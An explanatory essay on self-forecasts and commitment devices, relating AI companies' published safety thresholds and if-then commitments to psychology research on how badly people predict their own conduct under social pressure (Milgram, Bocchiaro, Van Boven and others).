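# Predicting one's own decisions under pressure, and committing in advance to AI safety thresholds

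## What is a self-forecast, and why would anyone bind a future decision?

A self-forecast is a prediction that a person or an organisation makes about its own conduct in a specified future situation. People make such predictions all the time, mostly without noticing, as when they assume they would speak up in a meeting or refuse an order. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published documents in which they define levels of dangerous ability and state what they will do if one of their models reaches them, up to withholding the model. How reliable those documents are depends partly on how well people predict their own choices under pressure, and partly on whether an arrangement made beforehand can keep them to the planned choice when their prediction was wrong.

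Suppose an AI company publishes this sentence in a quiet year: "We will not release a model that can walk a novice through making a biological weapon until we have safeguards that prevent it." None of its models comes close to having this ability. Two years later, its newest model shows the ability in a test, and a rival launches a competing product the same week. The safeguards need another three months, customers are waiting, and some of the engineers think the test was too easy. All of this is situational pressure, meaning features of the moment of decision that push the choice one way. The directors felt none of it when they approved the sentence, but the following Monday they release the model before the safeguards are ready.

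### Four things the sentence could have been

"We will not release it" might have been a statement of what the company intended to do. The entry on intention in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates intending to do something in the future from doing something intentionally now, and only the first matters here. Intentions are easy to revise. Someone who intends to take the train and then drives has made no error and wronged nobody.

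As a self-forecast, the same words describe what the company expected to do. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and it can include a probability. A director might sincerely intend to hold the model back and still, if a colleague pressed her for a number, put the chance of doing so at 60 per cent. Saying "I will, though I may well not" sounds odd in conversation, which helps explain why people treat the intention as a forecast.

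When a company promises restraint to governments, customers and rivals, it owes them that restraint, and they may plan around it. According to the entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, promissory obligations are voluntary and owed only to the people to whom the promise was made. A later edition of the entry quotes David Hume, who thought it one of the most mysterious operations imaginable that a form of words could create a duty, and compared it to transubstantiation. Creating a duty this way has a practical weakness, because the words change what the company owes but not what it is able to do.

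A commitment device is an arrangement made now that removes a future option or makes it less attractive. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes such devices as altering the choice situation or its incentives. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, collected everyday examples, such as the alarm clock across the room and the Christmas savings account that pays less interest but keeps the money out of its owner's reach. He had also heard of a corporate dining room where staff phoned in their lunch orders at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and could get nothing else at noon. The AI company could have deposited a large sum that it would forfeit on early release, or given an outside body the power to veto the launch. Publishing a sentence is a much weaker device, because it puts only some of the company's reputation at stake, and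 how much depends on who is watching.

People can want to do one thing and expect to do another. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes a man who, before dinner, wants to skip dessert but knows he will eat it. Because he expects to give in, he looks for a way to stop himself. A man with the same weakness who expected to resist would see no need for precautions. A mistaken self-forecast can therefore lead someone to turn down an arrangement that would have helped, and then to give in.

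### Why a promise breaks

From the events of that Monday, outsiders can tell only that the company said it would hold the model back and then did not. This could have happened in several quite different ways, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What happened inside the company | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A bad forecast | The directors meant it, knew a rival might launch at an awkward time, and expected to hold firm anyway. | Earlier papers discuss this very situation, and nothing about the model or the market came as a surprise. |
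| New information | Further work showed the model to be less dangerous than the test suggested. | The same findings would have justified release in a week with no rival launch. |
| Changed circumstances | The rival's product already gives novices the same help, so holding back would protect hardly anyone. | The company named this condition in advance, or can show how little its own release adds to the danger. |
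| A promise never meant firmly | The directors wanted the goodwill and always planned to decide on the day. | Loose wording, no budget for the safeguards, private remarks at odds with the public ones. |

New information is a good reason to change course, and tests of dangerous abilities sometimes mislead. A model may appear to have a dangerous ability when it has only memorised similar tasks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It may also appear to lack an ability that better prompting or extra tools would bring out. But a developer can always argue that the test was too easy, and that argument is most tempting when a rival has just launched a model.

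Some companies measure a new model by its marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, a rival's reckless launch makes a company's own launch look safer. A company can allow for this honestly by writing an escape clause in advance, a condition under which it may set the commitment aside, such as a competitor going ahead without safeguards. If that condition is met, releasing the model doesn't break the commitment, though readers who remember only the headline commitment may feel that it does.

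To tell most of these histories apart, we would need to know whether the directors would have released the model if the rival had launched three months later. If they would have, the facts about the model probably drove their decision. If not, the launch did, and we would still need to know whether it changed the stakes or only the directors' mood. Nobody can rerun one company's decision to find out, but researchers can ask some people to predict what they would do in a situation, then put many others in it with and without the pressure. Such experiments are therefore relevant to corporate promises, even though individuals and companies are very different. A kept promise is also ambiguous, because a company whose model never came near the danger level has not shown how it would behave if one did.

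### Ulysses and the mast

Even a perfect forecaster may have reason to bind a future decision, because a plan that is best when they make it can be one they later prefer to abandon. This is called time inconsistency.

The standard illustration is from the *Odyssey*, in a passage that Schelling quotes at the start of his 1980 essay. Ulysses, or Odysseus, must sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and survive. On advice, he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to add more rope if he begs to be released. He expects to beg, so he makes sure in advance that his crew won't free him, rather than relying on his character to resist.

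Schelling defines the idea by asking what a person would choose if he could decide early and could not change his mind later. If that choice differs from the one he knows he will make when the time comes, he has a reason to frustrate his later self. An ordinary change of mood gives him no such reason. A traveller who expects to want the late film and makes sure his hotel room has a television is serving his later preference. If he instead asks for a room without one, he is working against that preference, and Schelling says he would even pay extra to have the television disconnected. Schelling credits a mid-1950s paper by Robert Strotz as the pioneering work in economics, and the formal model of self-control grew from that paper.

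It is sometimes unclear whether to side with the earlier self or the later one. The bones of the Sirens' victims show that a sailor is right to bind himself in advance, but Schelling gives a harder case from his own boyhood. After seeing a film about Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision every evening while he was warm, then woke up cold every night and cursed his earlier self. Schelling admits that he still does not know whether the cold nights would have done him any good. A board that sets a danger threshold in a quiet year is in a somewhat similar position, since the discomfort will fall on whoever has to decide later. The board may see some things more clearly when it is calm, but it can still choose the wrong rule.

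A related drawback of the rope is that it holds the captain whether he is responding to temptation or to new information. If the Sirens had been warning him about rocks, he would have struggled and shouted in the same way, and his crew would have added more rope. Likewise, any device strong enough to stop the directors from giving in on that Monday will also stop them from acting on a sound discovery that the test was wrong, unless somebody has built in a way to tell the two apart.

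In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Elster (2000) calls self-binding "precommitment" and separates people's reasons for it from the devices they use. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, takes up the traditional picture of precommitment as a decision made calmly to forestall later ones made in passion. The AI company fits that picture only partly. Its directors may be frightened or excited the week they decide, but they may also calmly work out that release is now the better option because the rival is already selling. Their choice would then be time-inconsistent even though passion played no part in it.

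Elster's friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. He also points out that Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears, which kept them from being tempted by the song and from hearing any new orders he gave. A company that writes its own threshold, runs its own test and judges the result can still release itself from the commitment. Seip's remark also suggests that a company might publish a threshold to get competitors or regulators to bind everyone else.

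### Thresholds, determinations and frameworks

AI developers use the term "capability threshold" for a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer has said it must strengthen safeguards, delay or halt. One example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. A model crosses it by giving "novices", people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reproduces the wording in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

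Developers' safety thresholds do not all measure the same thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI defines its cyberattack thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by how much additional harm to expect from a model. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

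An if-then commitment attaches a consequence to the threshold: "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place, or we wait". In one of the plainest examples, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, Meta will not release a model it rates "high" risk and will stop development of one it rates "critical". The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends leaving a buffer, so that the "then" part takes effect when tests suggest the dangerous ability is close.

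Someone still has to decide whether the "if" has come true, and that official judgement is called the determination. OpenAI made one about its models o1-preview and o1-mini, which it placed at "medium" biological risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. OpenAI's rules at the time let it deploy a model that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, so a score one grade higher, "high", would have barred deployment. A determination isn't always a clear yes or no. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

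A frontier safety framework combines these parts in one document. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, has separate sets of thresholds for misuse, for the automation of AI research, and for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is another example, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023.

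METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Twenty had promised to by then, sixteen of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published nothing and two more, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine large developers on evidence up to June 2026, still found no full framework from Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai.

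The figure of twelve overstates how many companies have bound themselves to anything. Only nine of the documents contain capability thresholds, by METR's reading, and only eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for their own revision, which is reasonable while the science is changing but also lets companies undo their own commitments.

A California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

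A duty to comply is worth little if nobody can tell what counts as compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' documents, describes commitments so vague that an outsider can hardly predict what a company will decide, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Scientists try to address much the same problem in their own work through pre-registration, which means recording hypotheses, tests and decision criteria before anyone sees the results. A developer that pre-registered a danger test would write down, before running it, which tasks the model will attempt and what score counts as crossing the threshold.

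## How well do people predict what they will do under social pressure?

When the AI company's directors approved their sentence about biological weapons, they were predicting how they would act in a situation none of them had experienced. Psychologists have been comparing predictions like this with actual behaviour since the 1960s.

### Orders from an authority

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. Whenever a man in the next room gave a wrong answer, an experimenter told the volunteer to press the next switch up. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteers didn't know that. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, recounts that in one version 26 of 40 volunteers, or 65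 per cent, went on to the last switch.

Milgram also asked people to predict how others would behave. A group of Yale seniors expected 1.2 per cent of participants to obey to the end, and 40 psychiatrists expected 0.125 per cent, according to *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999). Milgram wrote to a colleague that the psychiatrists had been very sure of themselves and wrong by a factor of 500. When he asked people what they would do themselves, most thought they would go no further than 135 volts, and nobody expected to pass 300.

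The gap between predicted and actual obedience is smaller than textbooks suggest. The 65 per cent obedience rate comes from particular versions of the experiment, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) put the overall rate at 43.6 per cent across 21 versions with 740 participants. Milgram's forecasters were also unusually inaccurate. Blass describes later work by Mixon, who read people the method section of Milgram's own paper and asked how 100 American men would behave. On average, women guessed that 34 would obey fully, and men guessed 44. When Mixon changed the description to make it clear that the learner was in danger, nobody predicted complete obedience. When he played the danger down, 90 per cent predicted it.

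Mixon concluded that forecasters and participants had been responding to different situations. A volunteer at the generator heard a calm scientist say that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, while a forecaster might read about an experiment in harming people. This objection applies to some degree to every study that compares predictions with behaviour, because a description always leaves out something that people in the room can see or hear. It explains why the forecasts were wrong, but it doesn't make them more accurate. People deciding in advance how they will behave also have only a description to go on, usually one they wrote themselves.

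*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) used a milder test in which people could also report the wrongdoing. At VU University in Amsterdam, a stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a sensory deprivation experiment in Rome whose participants had panicked and, in some cases, hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but he and his colleague had not let them. He wanted to repeat the experiment in Amsterdam and asked the student to write a message persuading those fellow students to sign up. The message had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it could not mention the dangers. He left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a university research committee, which the student could use to report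 him anonymously.

Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5 per cent) wrote the message and did not report him, 21 (14.1 per cent) refused, and 14 (9.4 per cent) reported him. Nine of those 14 had also written the message, so 83 per cent of the students did what he asked. The researchers described the situation in detail to another 138 students at the university. Only 3.6 per cent of them thought they would comply, while 31.9 per cent expected to refuse and 64.5 per cent expected to report him.

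Part of the gap between predicted and actual reporting may come from how the experiment was described. Readers learned about the forms and the mailbox as part of a story about an unethical experiment, whereas the students in the laboratory had to take an interest in paperwork that the experimenter had mentioned in passing. The researchers noticed that students who refused tended to stop paying attention to their surroundings and never looked into the forms. The shortage of refusals is harder to explain away, since a student could end the matter by saying "no" once, without penalty.

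### Knowing about Milgram

If people underestimate social pressure because nobody has told them how strong it is, telling them should make their predictions more accurate. Philip Mazzocco and colleagues at Ohio State University tested this in a 2025 *Current Psychology* paper, which Neuroscience News describes in *Most People Overestimate Their Moral Courage Under Pressure*. They had 414 adults read an account of Milgram's experiment written as if the reader were the volunteer. Half of the readers also learned that 65 per cent of the real participants had continued to the highest shock. Everyone then predicted when they would stop and when the average person would.

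On average, people predicted that they would stop at about switch 7 and that the average person would stop at about switch 12. In the study's published materials, *Basic Instructions for Participants*, those switches give 105 and 180 volts, and the learner starts knocking on the wall only after switch 20. People who had read the 65 per cent figure gave significantly higher estimates for the average person, but not for themselves.

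Even the estimate for other people was too low. If 65 per cent of participants press all 30 switches, the average stopping point cannot be below 19. The text told readers that the experiment would end after a fourth refusal, but a volunteer in Milgram's laboratory who had just heard "You have no other choice, you must go on" did not know that one more refusal would end the experiment. This cannot explain why the readers' predictions for themselves differed so much from their predictions for the average person. In two other studies, with 1,617 participants, people imagined a laboratory task that would kill an animal. Those who already knew about the obedience experiments expected more obedience from others than those who did not, but no more from themselves.

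In an unpublished 1982 experiment that Blass recounts, Shelton had 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and answer questions about it. She then put them in charge of a similar session, in which they had to keep a "teacher" giving shocks. The teacher, an actor, grew anxious and angry, came close to tears and pleaded to stop. Twenty-two of the 24 kept ordering the teacher to continue, up to 450 volts. Although they had just read about people obeying an experimenter, they apparently did not notice that they were doing the same.

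### Offence, embarrassment and generosity

People also misjudge what they will do in awkward situations where nobody gives an order. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a 32-year-old man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. The instructions were to write how they would react, not how they should. Sixty-two per cent said they would ask why he wanted to know or tell him the question was out of place, 28 per cent said they would walk out or confront him rudely, and 68 per cent would refuse to answer at least one question.

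The researchers then advertised a research assistant job and had male interviewers ask 25 of the women who applied the same three questions. All 25 answered every question, and none left, told the interviewer off or reported him. Nine of the women (36 per cent) politely asked why he had asked the questions, though most of them waited until he invited questions at the end of the interview. Summaries of the experiment often say that no one confronted the interviewer, which is therefore a little too strong. If a polite challenge at any point counts as confrontation, the predicted rate was 62 per cent and the actual rate was 40 per cent. For refusing to answer, the predicted rate was 68 per cent and the actual rate was zero.

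*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment on bystanders by Kerry Kawakami of York University in Canada and her colleagues. They recruited 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half sat in a room with a white actor and a black actor, each posing as another volunteer. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee while leaving the room. The white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. Afterwards, each volunteer chose one of the two as a partner for a word task. The other half of the volunteers were only told about the scene and predicted what they would do. Between 10 and 20 per cent of these forecasters said they would choose the white partner after a racist comment, but 63 per cent of the people in the room did. Forecasters who watched a video shot from the volunteer's seat were no more accurate.

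Volunteers who heard the white actor make a racist comment reported no more distress than those who heard the actor say nothing, and they were, if anything, more likely to choose the white partner. This comparison counts against the explanation that they were upset but too embarrassed to show it. The forecasters had expected the remark to matter a good deal to them. The experiment provides less evidence about courage, because nobody had to challenge the speaker.

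Embarrassment alone can lead people to mispredict what they will do. In *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) offered a random group of students in a large lecture class $5 to mime something, such as a stapler or a willow tree, in front of everyone. They asked the other students whether they would accept that offer. Of those predicting, 31 per cent said they would accept, but only 15 per cent of those with the real offer did. In a second class, where the task was to dance alone for a minute to "Super Freak", the figures were 31 and 8 per cent. Students answered on paper, and the instructor called on only a few of those who agreed, so nobody would notice a refusal.

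In most of these studies the forecasters wanted to look good, at least to themselves. Someone who claims to be more generous than average may be overrating herself or underrating everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, tried to determine which. The Psychologist (2014) describes this line of research, in which people predict whether they and their peers will give to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote. They regularly rate themselves as much more likely than their peers to do these things. The Psychologist reports that the forecasts about peers are more accurate, so the error is mainly in how people see themselves.

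That finding does not hold for every kind of pressure. In the miming experiment, students with the hypothetical offer thought that 43 per cent of their classmates would perform, which was further from the truth than the 31 per cent who said they would do it themselves. In Amsterdam, the forecasters expected 19 per cent of average students to comply, far below the 77 per cent who did, though their forecasts about themselves were even less accurate. People may have a fair idea of how often their peers give to charity because they have seen it many times, whereas few have seen anyone refuse a researcher's orders.

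### How good is the evidence?

Most of these comparisons set one group's predictions against a different group's behavior. The women who imagined the harassing interview were 19 on average and had not applied for anything. The interviewees were 22 on average and had answered a job advertisement, so they had something to lose by walking out. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the groups, and from a desire for the job that the written scenario could not create. The miming and dancing experiments assigned people to groups at random, which deals with the first problem.

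Following the same people from prediction to decision gives even better evidence. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2010) offered students $2 to tell the class a funny story five days later. In the comparison group of 30, ten agreed, but only four went ahead when the researchers asked again on the day. Students in Amsterdam who predicted that they would act heroically lost nothing by being wrong and could enjoy the thought of it, so their forecasts could be dismissed as idle talk. That objection doesn't apply here, because the ten students who agreed to tell a story believed they were signing up to do it.

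Asking people for a forecast can change what they do, which is a drawback of following the same people from forecast to decision. To test why such forecasts fail, Van Boven and his colleagues had shown another 31 students a frightening film clip before making the offer. Only two agreed, and none of the 31 told a story on the day. The researchers took this as a sign that predictions partly fulfil themselves. If so, the four students who performed may have done so partly because they had said they would, and the true error would be larger than the measured error.

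Nearly all the participants were students, apart from Milgram's volunteers and Mazzocco's online sample. Students have little experience of job interviews or of saying no to a professor, and people who have faced a situation many times may well predict their own behavior in it better. The participants also decided alone, whereas a board decides as a group and can look up what it said last time.

Several scenes were staged, and a participant who suspects this may go along because he trusts that nobody will be harmed. The Amsterdam researchers dropped 11 of their original 160 participants for being suspicious. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* avoided this problem by having volunteers send real shocks to another person. Of about 800 people tested over the years, 27 disobeyed. Blass quotes a reply to the objection from Hamilton's review of a book by Mixon. Hamilton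 wrote that Milgram's volunteers perhaps did not believe that a respectable laboratory would let anyone die, but they pressed the switches anyway. She compared them to employees who make an unsafe product and assume that the company would not endanger its customers.

Milgram's obedience findings have replicated well. In a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts, 70 per cent of participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent at the same point in Milgram's version, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. A Polish team using a similar procedure got 90 per cent. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) also found levels close to Milgram's, wherever they held the sessions and however they justified them. FORRT's *Behavioral Study of obedience*, a record of replications, lists one mixed result, from a 2018 version in virtual reality.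 But the rates in Blass's survey of earlier replications range from 28 per cent in an Australian study to 91 per cent in an American one, with no trend over the years.

But these repeats show only what people do, not how far that differs from what they predict. The evidence for that difference is strongest in the embarrassment experiments, because the same group of researchers found it several times with different tasks. In the 2010 paper they repeated the dancing offer, for $2, and 33 per cent of students predicted they would accept, but only 2 of the 61 who got the real offer did. The harassment result comes from just 25 interviewees. Finding no refusals among so few people is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 12 per cent, which is still far below the 68 per cent who predicted they would refuse.

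### When people behave better than they predicted

Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould reported the opposite error in 2011. They gave one group a maths test on which it was easy to cheat, and asked another group to predict how much they themselves would cheat on the same test. The first group cheated less than the second group predicted. A later team repeated the experiment online with 1,839 Canadians in a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study's plan before anyone collected the data. People again cheated less than predicted, and the gap was large.

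Van Boven and his colleagues discuss another exception, a 1980 experiment in which Sherman asked people whether they would sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. More people sang than had predicted they would. Van Boven's group suggest that singing to a stranger on the phone is less embarrassing than performing for classmates. They add that Sherman's callers asked for a favour and offered no money, and that people respond better to requests for favours.

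These findings may fit together if people underestimate the feelings a situation will produce, whichever way those feelings push them. Someone who could cheat on a test feels uneasy about cheating, and Teper and her colleagues recorded more bodily arousal in people taking the test than in those imagining it. In the Amsterdam laboratory, defying the experimenter was the uncomfortable choice. People who leave this unease out of their predictions would expect to cheat more, and to defy the experimenter more, than they actually do.

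The results also fit a simpler account, that people do whatever takes the least effort or causes the least friction at the time. Refusing, reporting, dancing and cheating all require a person to do something out of the ordinary, and people did less of each than they had forecast. Singing for a polite caller breaks this pattern but still fits the account, because saying no would have been awkward. The two accounts overlap considerably, and both were devised after the results were known. To separate them from the idea that people overrate their virtue, a researcher could keep the maths test but have the other people in the room urge everyone to cheat. If either account is right, people should then cheat more than they predicted, rather than less.

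It may also matter that cheating on a maths test in a psychology study is not very shameful, so people can predict that they would do it without much damage to their self-image. Few would as readily predict that they would talk their friends into a dangerous experiment.

### The size and direction of the error

The table sets out the comparisons in which people forecast a brave or principled act, starting with the one that followed the same people.

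| Act | Forecast | Behaviour | Who was compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the class a funny story for $2 | 33% | 13% | The same 30 students, five days apart | Van Boven and colleagues, 2010 |
| Miming for $5 | 31% | 15% | Two random halves of a class | Van Boven and colleagues, 2005 |
| Dancing for $5 | 31% | 8% | Two random halves of a class | Van Boven and colleagues, 2005 |
| Dancing for $2 | 33% | 3% | Students assigned at random | Van Boven and colleagues, 2010 |
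| Passing over a partner who made a racist comment | 80–90% | 37% | Two halves of a group of 120 | Yong, on Kawakami |
| Refusing to answer a harassing question | 68% | 0% | Separate groups of 197 and 25 | Woodzicka and LaFrance |
| Refusing or reporting an unethical request | 96% | 24% | Separate groups of 138 and 149 | Bocchiaro and colleagues |

The gaps between predicted and actual behavior range from 16 to 72 percentage points. The better-controlled experiments found smaller gaps, which may be partly because loose designs inflate the error. But the better-controlled experiments also tested a less serious kind of pressure, and only a third of their forecasters said they would perform, which limited how large the gap could be. When the offer was real, the share who performed was between half and nine-tenths lower than forecast. No single correction could turn a forecast into a realistic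 estimate, because the error depends heavily on the situation and on what counts as the act.

The direction of the error is easier to predict. People overestimate how often they will do whatever causes friction at the time. This is usually the principled act, but with cheating it is the dishonest one. The AI company's directors have customers waiting and a rival's product on sale, so holding the model back would cause friction. This evidence suggests that they overestimated how likely they were to hold it back.

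It is hard to predict which individuals will resist. Bocchiaro and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire on six broad personality traits, including honesty, and found no significant differences between those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. Only 35 people refused or reported, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a modest difference.

A forecast can still be informative, depending on what the person predicts. In the comparison group of the funny-story experiment, all 20 students who said they would not perform were right. Of the ten who said they would, four performed and six backed out.

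## Why do these forecasts go wrong, and can they be improved?

The six students who agreed to tell their class a funny story and then backed out presumably meant it when they agreed. Psychologists and economists have several explanations for errors like theirs. More than one may apply to the same person, but they suggest different ways to improve the forecast.

### Forecasting from the intention

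When people estimate how likely they are to do something, they may instead be judging how strongly they intend to do it now, which is easier. The psychologists Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed this in 2006, along with the idea that people then adjust too little for whatever might get in the way. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) tested the idea on ordinary plans. Shoppers leaving a hardware store put the chance of finishing their home or garden project within 30 days at 92 per cent on average, but 75 per cent of them finished. In a telephone survey in Ontario, people named a household project or an outing that they had not yet started. They put the chance of doing it within three months at 67 per cent, but 31 per cent did it.

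These people's errors do not seem to come from forgetting about obstacles. The researchers had some of them rate the likely difficulties and competing demands before making a forecast, and others only afterwards. Rating the obstacles first made no reliable difference in either survey. People did not underestimate the obstacles either, because when interviewers called back three months later, they rated them about as serious as they had expected.

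The remaining possible cause was the intention itself. In the telephone survey, people with stronger intentions made higher forecasts, but their completion rate didn't rise as much, so those with the strongest intentions were the most overoptimistic. The hardware store data show the same pattern less clearly, perhaps because nearly 80 per cent of the shoppers gave their intention the highest possible rating. If this explanation is right, the AI company's directors may have overestimated their chance of holding the model back partly because they sincerely meant to.

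These surveys help explain why plans in general fall through, but not why people fail to foresee the effect of pressure, because they covered plans like painting a living room, where nobody is pressuring the person.

### The empathy gap

Calm people often fail to foresee how they will choose when they are emotional or under pressure. Psychologists call this the empathy gap. It would explain why so few students volunteered for the funny story after Van Boven and his colleagues showed them a frightening film clip, since they could already feel some of the fear that the calm students had left out of their predictions.

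Fear is hard to induce in equal amounts, so Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) used tiredness in *Failures in Forecasting*. They had people do either five or twenty rounds of a tedious task and then say how much more of it they would do for extra pay. Some of those who had done five rounds also predicted how they would answer after twenty, and they overestimated their own willingness by about 30 per cent. Other participants did the same task and earned money for correctly guessing the workers' answers. These participants overestimated tired workers' willingness by about 50 per cent when fresh, and underestimated fresh workers' willingness by about 21 per cent when tired. Their guesses were accurate on average when they were in the same state as the workers.

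A fresh person may not yet know how dull the task becomes, and Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch attribute roughly half of the 50 per cent error to this. But some people guessed about fresh workers while fresh themselves, then made the same guess again after getting tired. Their first guesses were right on average, while their second were about 19 per cent lower and less accurate. Ignorance cannot explain this change, because by then they had experienced both states.

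Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to treat one's current state as if it will last or as if others share it. Being tired of a dull task is very different from watching a rival take one's customers. But if the bias works similarly in both situations, the directors will misjudge beforehand how launch week will affect them. They may misjudge it again afterwards, when they are calm and trying to work out why they gave in.

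### Conscience and circumstances

Forecasts also depend on whether people are thinking about one person or many. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness* (2013), Critcher and Dunning told 91 Yale students about a large survey of academic honesty. Some estimated what percentage of the students surveyed had been honest over the past 30 days. Others estimated the chance that one of them, picked at random and identified only as LB, had been honest. The two answers should match, because nothing distinguishes LB from the rest. The average estimate was 48 per cent for the group and 62 per cent for LB, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment.

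Critcher and Dunning argue that people think about conscience when predicting what an individual will do, but about social norms and pressures when predicting what a group will do. In a later experiment, Cornell students predicted how often others would do things like give up a bus seat or cheat in an exam. They also rated how strongly conscience and social forces push people to do the right thing in each case. Forecasts about individuals followed the ratings of conscience, while those about the student body followed the ratings of social forces.

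The researchers then tried making generous acts less of a moral matter, for example by having the money go to the US Chamber of Commerce instead of Doctors Without Borders. Students gave an individual a 50 per cent chance of doing the more moral acts and the group 40 per cent. For the less moral versions, the figures were 36 and 33 per cent. The gap narrowed, as the explanation implies, but the change fell just short of statistical significance.

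These forecasts were about other people, and there was no correct answer to compare them with because the honesty survey was fictitious. Applying the finding to self-forecasts is an inference, though a plausible one, since someone predicting her own conduct is thinking about a single person, the one whose conscience she knows best.

### Motives that appear in the moment

The women who only imagined Woodzicka and LaFrance's harassing job interview had no real job at stake, and they may not have considered that they would want the job. In *Double Victimization in the Workplace*, Diekmann, Sillito Walker and colleagues (2013) asked 18 people what would motivate them in that interview. Only four said getting the job would be important, and two mentioned getting along with others.

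The researchers then asked 59 women to predict their reactions to the same questions. Before reading about the interview, about two-thirds of them spent two minutes thinking about how important it would be to get the job, or to get along with people. This lowered two of their four forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average predicted likelihood of walking out fell from 3.9 to about 2.7, and that of telling the interviewer it was none of his business from 4.1 to between 3.0 and 3.4. The forecasts of reporting him or doing nothing did not change significantly.

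Even the lowered forecasts were too high, since none of the 25 women in the real interview walked out. Diekmann and her colleagues did not put their own participants through an interview, so the experiment does not show whether two minutes of thought would have changed what anyone did.

Mistaken self-forecasts also affect how people judge those who give in. In another of these experiments, women read about a candidate who answered all three questions. The more confrontational they expected to be in her place, the lower they rated her. When a different group first thought about how much they would want the job, their average rating of a candidate who had answered rose from 2.9 to 4.4 out of 7. Someone who sees a company abandon a safety commitment may likewise blame its leaders' character and assume that better people would have kept it.

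### Why experience doesn't correct the error

In the Ontario telephone survey, people aged 40 and over overestimated their chances of following through by 38 percentage points, compared with 33 points for younger people, despite having had more time to notice when their plans fall through.

One reason may be that people forget what they predicted. Three days before the 2005 Super Bowl, *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* (Meyvis, Ratner and Levav, 2010) asked Philadelphia Eagles fans how happy they would be, in general, five days after the game if their team lost. After the Eagles lost, the 19 fans rated their happiness at 4.9 on a 7-point scale. They had predicted 3.9 but remembered predicting 4.5, so they remembered an error of 0.4 points when it had been 1.0. After the 2008 presidential election, 73 supporters of John McCain misremembered their predictions in the same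 way.

The researchers used jellybeans to test whether this stops people from learning. Students expected a middling flavour to taste quite different after their favourite flavour than after their least favourite, but the difference was much smaller than they had expected. They then made a similar forecast about ice cream. Those who had just seen their original jellybean forecast reduced the effect they expected by 31.8 points, compared with 11.9 points for the others.

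All these forecasts were about feelings. Actions are easier to check, and a student who stayed in her seat is unlikely to falsely remember dancing. But she may well misremember how sure she had been that she would dance. Writing down the forecast and its probability takes almost no effort and would deal with that problem.

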